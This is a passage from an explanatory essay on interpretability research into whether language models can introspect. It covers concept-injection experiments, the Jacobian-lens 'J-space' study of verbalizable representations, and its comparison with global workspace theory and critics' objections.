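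Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain as anomaly detection alone. He gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the answer, didn't have the same effect. The model's reply therefore depended on whether its earlier activations matched the word.

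This is a limited kind of access to content. A mechanism that compares an earlier state with a later word has to be sensitive to what distinguishes "bread" from "horse", but it might only measure how likely the word was, given the earlier activations, without identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to knowledge of injections and say that other mechanisms may matter elsewhere. Lindsey found that this effect peaked at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, which suggests that models have several narrow abilities rather than a general ability to inspect themselves.

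### Representations a model could put into words

Injection starts with a concept and asks whether the model can report it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic approached the problem from the other side and looked for the internal states that a model is in a position to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at every later one. A matrix of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. For a single prompt, it mixes what a state generally disposes the model to write with what it happens to do in that context. They therefore averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

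*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by *J* and then by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a ranked list of tokens. It also assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Adding the direction for "horse" to the activations makes the model more likely, on average, to write "horse" now or later.

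Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding a few of these directions together with positive weights. The part of an activation inside the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest lies outside it.

The researchers' main intervention was to swap the strengths of two concepts in an activation. If an activation had strength 3 along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along the "ant" direction, they exchanged the two values and left everything else alone. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, the swap produced the answer that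 fit the new concept 70% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space mattered more than other parts of the activations. They represented the unstated step by a different method and split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part, which made up most of the representation. When they also held the relevant J-space values at their normal level, the outside part's rate fell to 6%, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space as well.

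They also tested whether different processes use the same state. They swapped "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests with months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to produce the right capital, language and continent, so these successes are better evidence that the effect fits the content than a single changed answer would be. The failures were concentrated among concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens, and the swaps worked poorly for numbers.

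### Used but not reported

The most relevant experiment on how use relates to report involved Spanish passages that never mentioned the language. Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether a French sentence had been inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during all four tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected the French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

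In another task, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the directions for numbers had no effect on where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked the model for the number of characters, numbers did appear, and swapping their directions changed its answer from 46 to 65.

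Ordinary ablation or patching can show that a model uses information about a passage's language. These experiments also show that different processes may get that information from different states, only some of which the model can report. This is the closest parallel in language models to the dissociation in blindsight. A researcher who asks a model which features it is using will therefore get an incomplete answer, even if the model reports everything it can.

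The J-space also affects the reports in injection experiments. When Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of an answer in which the model claimed to have detected a thought, the concept it was most likely to name was "elephant". That word was already prominent in the J-lens while the model read the question, so a default guess may sometimes be a correct report of a state that nobody injected. This doesn't obviously explain Qwen's preference for "apple", since Lederman and Mahowald found no high probability for "apple" inside Qwen without an injection.

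Gurnee and colleagues then injected "lightning" only while the model read the question. In most trials of this kind, the model named the injected concept and didn't write the word earlier in its answer. They conclude that the state makes a concept available for report without forcing the model to say it. But "lightning" would hardly have fit earlier in the answer, so a persistent bias towards the word might also show up only where the sentence needed a concept.

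Gurnee and colleagues found a possible sign that the model monitors its own states. They told it not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence, but the concept nearly always appeared in the J-lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of these trials, compared with 17% for a version of the model that had only learned to predict text. Neither version produced such words when told to think about the concept. They cautiously interpret this as the model registering its failure, but the instruction alone could have prompted the words. Comparing failed and successful attempts at suppression would help to decide between these explanations, but with these prompts the model almost never succeeded.

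### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where all these processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to this workspace because its contents can be reported, change on instruction, serve as steps in reasoning, and supply many different processes, while routine processing continues without them. When they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

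They also describe limits to the resemblance. They found no clearly separate processes competing to enter the workspace. Signals in the brain circulate through loops, whereas a language model passes them from layer to layer in one direction while computing each token. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from outside experts the company invited. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see close similarities to the human workspace and propose further tests. They had discussed the study with Lindsey while it was in progress, and some of its later findings were partly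 a response to their questions, so their commentary is informed but not wholly independent.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* is more hostile. It calls the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" and objects to the focus on representations that a model can put into words. This focus does create a problem of circularity, because the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on what the model writes and so could hardly have found states that the model was unable to report. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection with report follows from the method. The same bias may affect their comparisons of what lies inside and outside the J-space, because they judge success by the words the model produces.

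Circularity doesn't explain all the results, though. The swap that changed the model's answer about the language of a Spanish passage didn't affect how it continued the passage, even though both tasks consist of producing words. The definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that difference, or that the directions it selects will carry the unstated steps of reasoning. The method does limit what the experiments can reveal about the rest of the model. The J-lens looks only for concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it might miss other states the model can report. The poor results for numbers could mean that the model calculates outside its workspace or that the J-lens doesn't capture how it represents numbers.

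The objection about consciousness is also separate from the question of access. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, the model described its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. But its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as waiting by the phone for bad news, became flatter in the same way. So the J-space contributes to how the model writes about experience in general, and the change in its self-descriptions is not evidence that the original ones reported anything it felt.
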